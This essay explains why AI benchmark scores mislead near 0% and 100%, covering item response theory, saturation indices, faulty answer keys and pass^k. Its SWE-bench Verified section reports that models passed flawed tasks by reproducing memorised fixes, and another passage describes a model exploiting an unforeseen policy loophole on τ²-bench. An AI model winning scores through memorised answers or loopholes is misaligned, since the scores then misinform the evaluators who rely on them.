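# Measuring AI progress with tasks models almost never solve and with benchmarks they have nearly mastered

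## What do floor, ceiling and saturation mean for an AI benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters plot those scores over time to judge how fast AI is improving. Both uses assume that a better system will get a better score, which is true over only part of a benchmark's range. A system can improve a great deal while its score stays at zero, and it can keep improving after its score is so close to perfect that it hardly changes.

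### From attempts to a score

A task is one problem with a test of success, such as a multiple-choice question in chemistry or a faulty program to repair. An attempt is one independent run of a model on one task. The AI company Anthropic calls this a "trial" in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its guide to building such tests. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attempt passes. For a multiple-choice question, the grader only has to match a letter. Grading is harder for an agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, and the grader must check whether the reservation exists in the database.

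The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its success rate on a task is the probability that a single attempt passes. If a benchmark had just two tasks, and a model's success rates on them were 90% and 50%, its average success rate would be 70%. The published score is usually an estimate of this average, because evaluators can run only a limited number of attempts.

The score is an indirect measure of the model's ability, and it also depends on other things. For an agent, one of these is the software that feeds the model its instructions and tools. Another is how the task is graded. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result, but the grader failed it because the task's author had not foreseen that solution.

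### The S-shaped curve

Suppose a benchmark has 100 bookkeeping tasks, each marked pass or fail, and three models take it. Ash can barely read a ledger, Birch is good enough to work as a trainee, and Cedar rarely makes a mistake. How should their scores relate to their abilities?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, propose a simple answer, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running measure that combines many benchmarks:

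score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Plotting score against ability gives an S-shaped curve.

Suppose the bookkeeping benchmark has a slope of 1, and that Ash is five units below its difficulty, Birch is level with it and Cedar is four units above it. The developers then improve each model by one unit.

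| Model | Ability minus difficulty, before | Score before | Score after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | −5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| Birch | 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| Cedar | +4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

All three models improved equally, but Birch passes 23 more tasks than before, while Ash and Cedar each pass about one more. Chance variation in a single run of the benchmark could easily hide a difference that small.

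The curve is therefore nearly flat when a model's ability is far below the tasks' difficulty, and the score there is zero or whatever blind guessing would get. The curve climbs steeply when ability is close to the difficulty, so a modest gain in ability produces a visible gain in score. It flattens again when ability is far above the difficulty. The bottom of the curve can be above 0% and the top can be below 100%. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25%, so the curve starts there and its midpoint moves up to 62.5%. Mistakes in the benchmark can keep the top below 100%, because a model that answers correctly will still fail a task whose answer key is wrong.

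How long a benchmark stays useful depends on the slope. A model's score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of ability if the slope is 1, and over 2.2 units if it is 2. The slope reflects how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. If all 100 bookkeeping tasks were about equally hard, a small gain in ability would take models from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. With a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the score rises more gradually.

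The curve is an approximation, and its weakest assumption is that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. When they fitted the formula to real scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Still, for benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, the formula accounted for about 71% of the variation on average. That is good evidence for the curve's general shape, but a rather poor basis for predicting any particular model's score. The fit is least trustworthy at the bottom of the curve, because few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

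Percentages compress differences at both ends of the curve, and converting them to log-odds undoes this. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a success rate of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39. The S-shaped curve becomes a straight line on the log-odds scale. In the bookkeeping example, a model's log-odds are its ability minus the difficulty, so a one-unit gain in ability multiplies the odds by 2.72 for Ash, Birch and Cedar alike. By this measure, Ash's move from 0.7% to 1.8% is as large as Birch's move from 50% to 73%, provided that the curve has this shape at such low success rates.

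### Floor effects, ceiling effects and headroom

A floor effect occurs when scores bunch at the bottom of the scale and hide real differences in ability. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so their scores would not show that o3 is stronger. Neither effect is unique to AI. Many preschool children score near the minimum on IQ tests designed for adults, which is why separate tests for young children exist.

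The floor can be hard to recognise when guessing raises it above zero. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-3.5 scores 30.56% on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which is only 11 more correct answers than guessing would produce on average, though it may look like the beginnings of scientific knowledge.

Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable score. The best result on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The headroom is then at most 3.7 percentage points, or about seven questions, and less if some of those seven have faulty answer keys.

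Whether a benchmark has a floor or ceiling effect depends on which models are tested on it. *SimGuide* (2026), a paper on how to describe a user's preferences to a planning agent, compared several kinds of description on the same benchmark tasks, making five comparisons for each of three models. The differences were statistically reliable in all five comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, in three for GPT-4o, and in only two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under most kinds of description, Claude already had perfect scores on a majority of the tasks, which left little room for a better description to raise its scores.

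A test at its ceiling can still be useful. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate so that developers have something to improve, from regression tests, which should stay near 100%. Regression tests are meant to catch updates that break something the system could already do, so a high and steady score is ideal because any fall is a warning. Developers can move tasks from capability tests to regression tests as their systems master them, but they can no longer use those tasks to measure improvement.

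### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable from one another and their scores are approaching the highest score the benchmark allows in practice, which may be below 100%. This definition is stricter than common usage, since people often call a benchmark saturated just because its scores look high.

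GPQA Diamond meets both conditions on any reasonable reading. The five best models on Vals AI's list score between 93.94% and 95.45%, a gap of three questions, and have little room to score higher. Vals AI has therefore stopped running the test on new models.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if the top models' scores are indistinguishable but far below the limit. For example, the five best models on the bookkeeping benchmark might all score around 22%. The models may share a weakness, the test may be too noisy to separate them, or the remaining tasks may be defective. Better models or better testing may spread the scores out again, as happened when developers introduced models that reason at length or use tools.

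*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, defines saturation more broadly, as a reduced ability to separate the models of interest, "often but not always near a scale ceiling". This includes much of what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Their narrower definition seems preferable because the remedies differ. A saturated benchmark needs harder tasks, while a stagnated one already has plenty and may need only repairs or time for models to improve. In practice the two can be difficult to tell apart, since evaluators seldom know the true limit. The index that Akhtar and colleagues computed for 60 benchmarks uses the best observed score in place of that limit, so it can be high for a stagnated benchmark too.

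Human-level performance has no particular connection to the point where benchmark scores level off. On GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs get 65% and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis. On Vals AI's list, o1 scores 73.23%, which is above the experts but 22 points below the present leader, and the benchmark kept separating stronger models from weaker ones across that whole range.

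If the tasks fairly sample a well-defined skill, models that cluster near the limit may simply have mastered it. For this reason, Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral. It becomes a problem when people read equal scores as equal ability, even though the models still differ in ways that the tasks are too easy to reveal.

### From hard to nearly solved

The problem became pressing because models now move so quickly from floor to ceiling. When *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, most models scored close to chance, though the largest version of GPT-3 reached 43.9%. By December 2021, DeepMind's Gopher had reached 60% (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021), already above the 57.1% that a forecast had given for June 2022. Leading models now routinely exceed 90%, according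 to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), against an estimated 89.8% for human experts. On GPQA Diamond, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about 50%. Two years later, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated", while calling its staying power remarkable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months.

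Ash's progress is as hard to see as Cedar's because the curve is flat at both ends. But models generally get better, so scores on a benchmark tend to move from the floor toward the ceiling. Tasks that are hopeless for today's models may start to separate next year's, while tasks that today's models have mastered are unlikely to show any further improvement. An evaluator who wants to follow progress therefore has to choose tasks based on what models may soon be able to do, as well as what they can do now.

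## How much does one attempt tell at different success rates?

Progress is hard to see at the flat ends of the S-shaped curve, but an evaluator could still detect it with enough tasks or attempts. Evaluators can use item response theory to calculate how many they need. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, developed the theory for examinations in the 1950s and 1960s. AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks, with models in place of students.

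### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A percentage score counts every task equally. If one student answers ten easy questions correctly and another answers ten hard ones, both get ten marks, although the second is probably stronger. Item response theory takes account of this by giving each task, or "item", its own curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to whole benchmarks. Here it applies to a single task and uses psychometricians' notation. In it, p is the success rate, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the slope, which psychometricians call the discrimination. They call the formula the two-parameter model because each task has its own a and b.

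Suppose reconciling a bank statement has a difficulty of 0, so a model with an ability of 0 passes half the time. A model with an ability of 1 passes 73% of the time if the task's discrimination is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. The task is therefore much better for distinguishing the two models when its discrimination is higher.

Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them from results. They give the same tasks to many models, record the passes and failures in a grid, and search for the values that make that grid most probable. The scale has no natural zero, so they have to choose one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, sets the average ability of its models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so a difficulty of 2 means a task is hard for that particular group of models.

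### Item information

An evaluator learns very little from watching a model fail a task it almost always fails or pass one it almost always passes. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attempt is most informative when its outcome is most uncertain, at a success rate of 50%.

Item information puts a number on this. Newsom (2025) gives the general definition: the square of the curve's slope, divided by the variance of the outcome. A steep slope helps because a small difference in ability then changes the success rate a lot, while variance is noise. For a task marked pass or fail, the variance is p(1 − p). The slope of the two-parameter curve is ap(1 − p), so:

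information = [ap(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a²p(1 − p)

| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Attempts needed to match 100 attempts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.001 | 25,025 |

An evaluator therefore needs about 25 times as many attempts at a 1% success rate as at 50% to estimate ability equally well. Information adds up across attempts, provided that passing one task does not itself make a model more or less likely to pass another. The standard error of the ability estimate, or the typical size of its error, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For example, 100 attempts at a 50% success rate, with a discrimination of 1, give 25 units of information and a standard error of 0.2.

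High discrimination can make up for a poor match between model and task, because information grows with the square of discrimination. An attempt at a task with a discrimination of 5 and a 1% success rate gives about as much information as an attempt at a task with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% success rate. But the success rate on a highly discriminating task rises over a narrow range of abilities and barely changes outside it. In an example from *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R* (Tan, 2024), raising the discrimination from 1.5 to 3.5 increases the peak information from 1.63 to 8.85 and makes the peak much narrower.

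*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing tasks by discrimination alone can leave strong models indistinguishable from one another. The 400 tasks with the highest discrimination, out of 41,871 from 11 benchmarks, only separated strong models from weak ones, so the stronger models' scores had practically no variance. The 1,000 tasks with the most information ranked the stronger models much as human voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Using every task gave a correlation of only 0.24. The comparison covered just a handful of strong models, so the exact figures are fragile, but the formula predicts the contrast.

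### Doubling the odds on 500 tasks

Suppose three models each attempt all 500 tasks in a benchmark once. The first has a 1% chance of passing each task, the second 50% and the third 98%. Their developers then double each model's odds of passing and run the benchmark again. Doubling the odds is a gain of 0.69 units of ability if the discrimination is 1.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Expected passes | Standard error of the change, in tasks | Gain in standard errors |
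|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5 → 10 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 67% | 250 → 333 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| 98% | 99% | 490 → 495 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The middle model's improvement is unmistakable, but the changes in the other two scores could easily be due to chance. A model whose success rate stayed at 1% would pass at least five more tasks on its second run than on its first about one time in 13. Detecting the gain from 1% as clearly as the gain from 50% would take about 9,000 tasks, or 18 times as many. The multiple is 18 rather than 25 because each attempt becomes more informative as the weak model's success rate rises.

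If success rates vary between tasks, assuming they are all the same overstates how much information the benchmark gives. A model could also average 1% by passing ten tasks half the time and never passing the other 490. With a discrimination of 1, one attempt at each task would then give 2.5 units of information in total, compared with about 5 if every task had a 1% success rate.

One attempt at a task the model solves 1% of the time gives as little information about its current ability as one attempt at a task it solves 99% of the time. An evaluator who replaces a saturated benchmark with nearly impossible tasks may therefore learn no more about current models. The hard task becomes more useful as the model improves. Once the model has gained two units of ability, one attempt at the hard task gives 0.065 units of information, nearly 50 times the 0.0014 units from one attempt at the easy task.

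Published scores near 0% or 100% can have narrow error bars even when evaluators know little about the model's ability. With 500 attempts, the standard error of the score is 2.2 percentage points at 50%, but only 0.4 points at 1% or 99%. The standard error of the ability estimate instead rises from 0.09 at 50% to 0.45 at 1% or 99%. Dividing the error in the score by the slope of the curve relating score to ability gives the error in ability. At 1%, the error in the score is five times smaller than at 50%, but the slope is 25 times smaller, so the error in ability is five times larger. A narrow error bar around 1% means that another run would probably give a similar score, but models of quite different abilities could all have produced that score.

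For the same reason, a small gap between two high scores can correspond to a large gap in ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 77 models' responses to 1,000 prompts from Anthropic Red Team, a collection of human attempts to provoke harmful replies. Sixty-seven of the models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates call for some caution, because a model that scored 99.9% gave only one unsafe response in 1,000, and a second would have halved its odds of responding safely.

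### Guessing rates and upper limits

The two ends of the scale are mirror images only if there are no lucky guesses and no faulty answer keys. To allow for guessing, psychometricians add a third parameter, the guessing rate c:

p = c + (1 − c)L

L stands for the two-parameter curve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a simple reading of the formula: a test-taker knows the answer with probability L, and otherwise guesses and is right with probability c. The information from one attempt becomes:

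information = a² × [(1 − p)/p] × [(p − c)/(1 − c)]²

Suppose a model can solve 1% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. In 10,000 attempts, it will solve 100 questions and guess another 2,475 correctly. Nearly all its passes are lucky guesses, so a pass is weak evidence that the model can solve the question. One attempt gives about 0.0003 units of information, about 1/34 of what it would give if guessing were impossible.

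The four-parameter model adds an upper limit d, which may be below 100%:

p = c + (d − c)L

information = a²(p − c)²(d − p)² / [(d − c)²p(1 − p)]

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* defines d as the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the reference answer, and uses low values of d to find questions with wrong answer keys. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the evaluator does not know which, even an arbitrarily strong model has at most a 95% chance of matching the reference answer on a task chosen at random.

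The next table gives the information from one attempt when the discrimination is 1. L is the success rate the model would have without lucky guesses or faulty answer keys.

| L | No guessing, no upper limit | Guessing rate of 25% | Upper limit of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0003 | 0.0094 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0074 | 0.0016 |

Guessing makes an attempt less informative mainly at low success rates, and faulty answer keys do so mainly at high ones. Tan shows that guessing also shifts the point where a question is most informative towards stronger test-takers, while an upper limit on the success rate, such as faulty keys create, shifts it towards weaker ones. With a guessing rate of 25%, a question is most informative when the success rate is about 68%.

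This gives near-zero tasks a statistical advantage over near-perfect ones, but only if lucky passes are practically impossible. When a model has to write a working program or derive a long formula, c may be very close to zero. An attempt at the bottom of the scale then gives about six times as much information as one at the top of a benchmark with 5% faulty keys. Even a small guessing rate reduces this advantage. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, the information per attempt falls by half at a true success rate of 1% and by about 90% at 0.1%.

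Evaluators also have to know the guessing rate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets it to 1 divided by the number of options. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says the rate is often lower in practice, partly because a tempting wrong answer can attract models that would have done better by choosing at random. The rate can also be higher. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that for language models it may reflect memorised answers or a preference for certain options.

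Only additional test-takers, not additional questions, provide more evidence about a question's lower limit. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes an experiment with a related model in which the number of questions rose from 4 to 40. The estimates of weak test-takers' abilities became far more precise, but the estimates of the original questions' lower limits depended as heavily as before on the researchers' prior assumptions. The guessing rate in the three-parameter model is at least as hard to estimate as these lower limits. The need for more test-takers is a problem for AI benchmarks, which often have thousands of questions but only a dozen or so models.

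Upper limits are hard to estimate too. Zhou and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond had the second-lowest average limit of their 11 benchmarks, and suggested that vague or badly designed questions caused this. The best models now answer more than 95% of those questions correctly, so weaknesses in the models Zhou and colleagues tested probably caused much of the shortfall.

### Uninformative tasks in real benchmarks

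*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applied the four-parameter model to 12 AI models and 29,309 tasks from the same 11 benchmarks. For the strongest model, 88.0% of the tasks gave near-zero information (less than 0.0001 units per attempt). For the weakest model, the share was 70.2%. The lowest share, 20.9%, was for a model a quarter of the way up the ranking.

These figures treat every task's difficulty as exactly known, although the estimates come from at most 12 models. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over each task's plausible difficulties, the shares fell sharply, to 6.5% for the strongest model and 9.3% for the weakest. This does not show that the other tasks are useful, because the method counts a task of very uncertain difficulty as somewhat informative simply because it might suit the model.

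The method may also overstate the uncertainty. It could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models, even though the group ranged from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues had obtained the same ranking of all 12 models from two separate subsets of their test data. The true shares probably lie between the two sets of figures. Today's leading models are much stronger than DeepSeek-V3, so the share of uninformative tasks on these benchmarks is presumably higher for them than for the strongest model in the study.

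Simple counts avoid some of these difficulties. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. There were 143 questions that every model answered correctly and 5 that none did, so 36.5% of the benchmark did not distinguish between the models. *MMGist* (2026) also found far more questions that were too easy than too hard when 12 models attempted 23,250 questions involving images, from 18 benchmarks. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. No model correctly answered any of the hardest 3.0%, and manual checks found that more than a quarter of those were defective.

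A benchmark can still rank models accurately when a large share of its tasks provide little information. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most informative tenth of its tasks in coding, mathematics and general knowledge reproduced the full ranking of 18 models almost exactly. The other nine-tenths may also have been useful, since Mandujano Reyes found that tasks chosen at random did about as well in a similar exercise. Models with widely different abilities are easy to rank, but differences between neighbouring models, or between successive versions of one model, are smaller and take more information to detect.

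Even hard benchmarks can give little information about strong models. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its creators selected because models at the time could not reliably answer them. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) gave 513 of the multiple-choice questions to 29 models. Average accuracy was only 17% on the questions that at least one model answered correctly. Yet the total information peaked at moderate ability and fell sharply at the ability levels of the two or three strongest models. The peak's location is uncertain because it shifted when the researchers repeated the fitting from different random starting values. They also used the two-parameter model, which has no guessing rate, although the questions had between 2 and 21 options.

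The shortage at the top also arises because Sharma and colleagues removed 85 questions that every model had failed. This is normal practice, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also discards tasks that all models pass or all models fail, because such tasks make the fitting unstable. But some of the 85 questions may be the best ones for measuring the next generation of models. When every model has failed a task, the results give a lower bound on its difficulty but no upper bound. The task may be just beyond the best model or impossible, and item response theory cannot distinguish the two until some model passes it.

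## What does a score near 100 per cent hide?

Suppose one model scores 96% on a benchmark and another scores 95%. They may be equally good, or the second may make twice as many mistakes as the first. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because the missing few per cent may come partly from bad luck, partly from wrong answer keys, and partly from mistakes that a model makes on one attempt but not on the next.

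### How tightly the leaders bunch

Akhtar and colleagues use a "saturation index" to measure how hard it is to tell the leading models apart. It compares the gap between their scores with the gap that chance could produce. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, and its five best models score 96%, 95.5%, 95%, 94% and 93%. The index uses only the first and fifth scores, so the gap is:

0.96 − 0.93 = 0.03

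Next comes the standard error of each score. For a score s on n tasks, the usual formula is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective sample size", by default √n, which is 20 here. The two standard errors are then:

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 20) = 0.044

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 20) = 0.057

The standard error of the gap combines them:

√(0.044² + 0.057²) = 0.072

The gap is therefore 0.03/0.072, or 0.42 standard errors. Calling this number R, the last step turns it into a value between 0 and 1:

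saturation index = e^(−R²) = 0.84

Identical scores give an index of 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap between scores widens. Akhtar and colleagues classify values from 0.7 to 0.9 as high saturation and anything above that as very high, so this benchmark has high saturation.

The square root is the odd step. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever look saturated. Shrinking n avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on how much n shrinks. The table applies three choices of n to the same five scores.

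| Effective sample size | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the number of tasks) | 0.322 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 20 (square root of 400) | 0.072 | 0.42 | 0.84 | High |
| 400 (every task counts) | 0.016 | 1.87 | 0.03 | Low |

Even in the last row, the gap is smaller than the 1.96 standard errors that statisticians conventionally require, so a benchmark can get the label "low" when its leaders are statistically indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues compared their default with the other two choices and found that the order of the benchmarks barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92. But only 23% of benchmarks kept their label under the first alternative, and 18% under the second. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

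The index can also be high for a benchmark on which scores have stagnated. If the five models had scored between 21% and 24% on the same 400 tasks, the index would be 0.95. This is higher than for the models that scored in the nineties, because chance variation is larger at the lower scores.

A more basic limit is that the formula treats the models as if they had taken separate tests, when they all attempt the same tasks. Comparing their results task by task can reveal differences that the totals hide. Suppose the 96% model passes everything that the 93% model passes, plus 12 more tasks. If the two were equally good, each of those 12 tasks would be a coin toss, and one or the other would win all 12 only about once in 2,000 times. Akhtar and colleagues could not make this comparison because they worked from public leaderboards, which usually give only total scores. For some benchmarks that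 look saturated on a leaderboard, individual task results may still show differences between the leading models.

### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which appeared in at least five reports from major AI developers. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them, and very high for 14. The features they found that saturated benchmarks most consistently shared were age and a small number of tasks.

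The effect of age is modest. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant on its own. It was clearer in a regression that accounted for size, popularity, format and several other features. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target. Old benchmarks were also written for weaker models, so they would probably become saturated even if developers never looked at them.

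The effect of size is partly built into the formula. If the benchmark in the example had 40,000 tasks instead of 400, the same five scores would give an index of 0.18 instead of 0.84. Larger benchmarks measure small differences more precisely, so the advice to write more tasks is sound. But the correlation is weak evidence that the leading models' scores differ more on large benchmarks.

Several popular remedies for saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with a fixed set of options. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks did seem to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

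The most noticed result concerns private test sets, which developers keep secret so that models can't train on the answers. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues call it a myth that keeping tests private protects them from saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to support that claim. If privacy made no difference, four benchmarks picked at random would all escape high saturation about 6% of the time. So even if all four private benchmarks had escaped it, that would have been only weak evidence that secrecy helps. Their actual record was mixed, which is very little evidence either way. Secrecy might still do a lot to prevent inflated scores, but the index doesn't measure that.

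### When the answer key is wrong

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or tasks that had leaked into training data. Akhtar and colleagues' slides call saturation on a faulty benchmark the worst case, because it makes people wrongly confident that a question about ability is settled.

Suppose the reference answer is wrong for 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, so that a perfect model scores 97%. A model that scores 96% is marked wrong on 40 questions, but only 10 of those are its own mistakes. A model that scores 95% makes 20 mistakes of its own, twice as many, although the two scores differ by only one point.

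The cap is only approximate, because a model can match a wrong answer by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's author, or by memorising the answer. A score of 98% on this benchmark would mean the model had matched at least ten wrong answers, so gains above the cap are a reason for suspicion.

Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. Each task comes from a real problem that programmers fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it writes a change. It passes if the changed code satisfies a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. Software engineers had already checked these tests in 2024, when three of them reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks and OpenAI kept the best 500.

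Over six months, the best score on those 500 tasks rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of solving the problem. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem but gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the described problem. One such task describes a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model that repairs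 only the described error fails.

If those 82 tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The leading model's 80.9% would then be less than three points below the maximum, although a fifth of the benchmark appears to remain. The true maximum could be higher or lower. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 tasks, which may also have faults, including tests so lax that they accept bad code. A model that had seen the answers also passed some of the "impossible" tasks.

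GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the whole benchmark. One of them requires a parameter called edit_only that the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that such a parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, and its solution included it. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to try to elicit memorised material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix, or details of the problem's exact wording, for at least some tasks.

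The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the description omits, a model that has memorised the original fix passes where a skilled programmer with no memory of the project fails. As the leading models solved the sound tasks, memorisation accounted for more of the remaining difference between them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

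### When the model corrects the experts

Errors in an answer key matter little while models are weak, because nearly all of the models' failures are real mistakes. In the example with 3% wrong answers, though, errors in the key account for 30 of the 40 failures of the model that scores 96%. At that level, when the model's answer differs from the key, the key is more likely to be wrong.

Physicists had this problem with *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished calculations from current research. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) estimate that a world expert without AI could do a typical calculation in about a day or less. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. The AI agents tested could search the web and run their own programs. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex software, got 49 right, for an average of under $3 per problem.

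Astra's score was lower at first because its answers to several problems did not match the experts' solutions. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own work. Once these were corrected, Astra's answers to those problems all proved right. Each error had lowered its score by two percentage points. No agent solved the one problem that Astra still failed. It requires working backwards from a curve to an equation that could have produced it, and the intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question. The practical limit of the test may therefore be 98%, which Astra has reached.

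The researchers rechecked solutions because Astra disagreed with them, so they would not have caught a solution that contained the same mistake as the model's. Rechecking only the apparent failures can raise a model's score but never lower it. It is still sensible when scores are near 100 per cent, since examining the few failures takes little work, as long as someone also checks a sample of the passes.

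The experiment also shows how little a near-perfect score may reveal about which model is best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and Astra solved the same 46 plus three more. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance that one of them solved all three of the problems on which they differed. Without web search, both solved 46. The weaker agents were much easier to separate, since Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems and two open-weight models solved 27 and 21.

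### Right once and right every time

Even with a corrected answer key, one attempt per task can't show whether the model would get the same tasks right again. Suppose two models, Elm and Fir, each score 97% on a set of 100 questions. Elm has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly. Fir always answers the same 97 correctly and gets the other three wrong.

Two measures separate them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts pass. If a model has a success rate of p on a task, and its attempts are independent, then:

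pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators work these out for each task and then take the average.

| Model | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm (could slip on any question) | 97% | almost 100% | 88.5% |
| Fir (always fails the same three) | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Elm is better if someone can check the answers and keep a good one, for example by seeing whether a program runs. Fir is better if the answers are used unchecked, particularly once its owner knows which questions not to give it. Pass^k penalises mistakes heavily. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six attempts is to count how many of the 15 possible groups of four are entirely correct, and a single mistake reduces that to five groups, or 33%.

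Google DeepMind built a benchmark around pass^k in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models can answer easy questions every time. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

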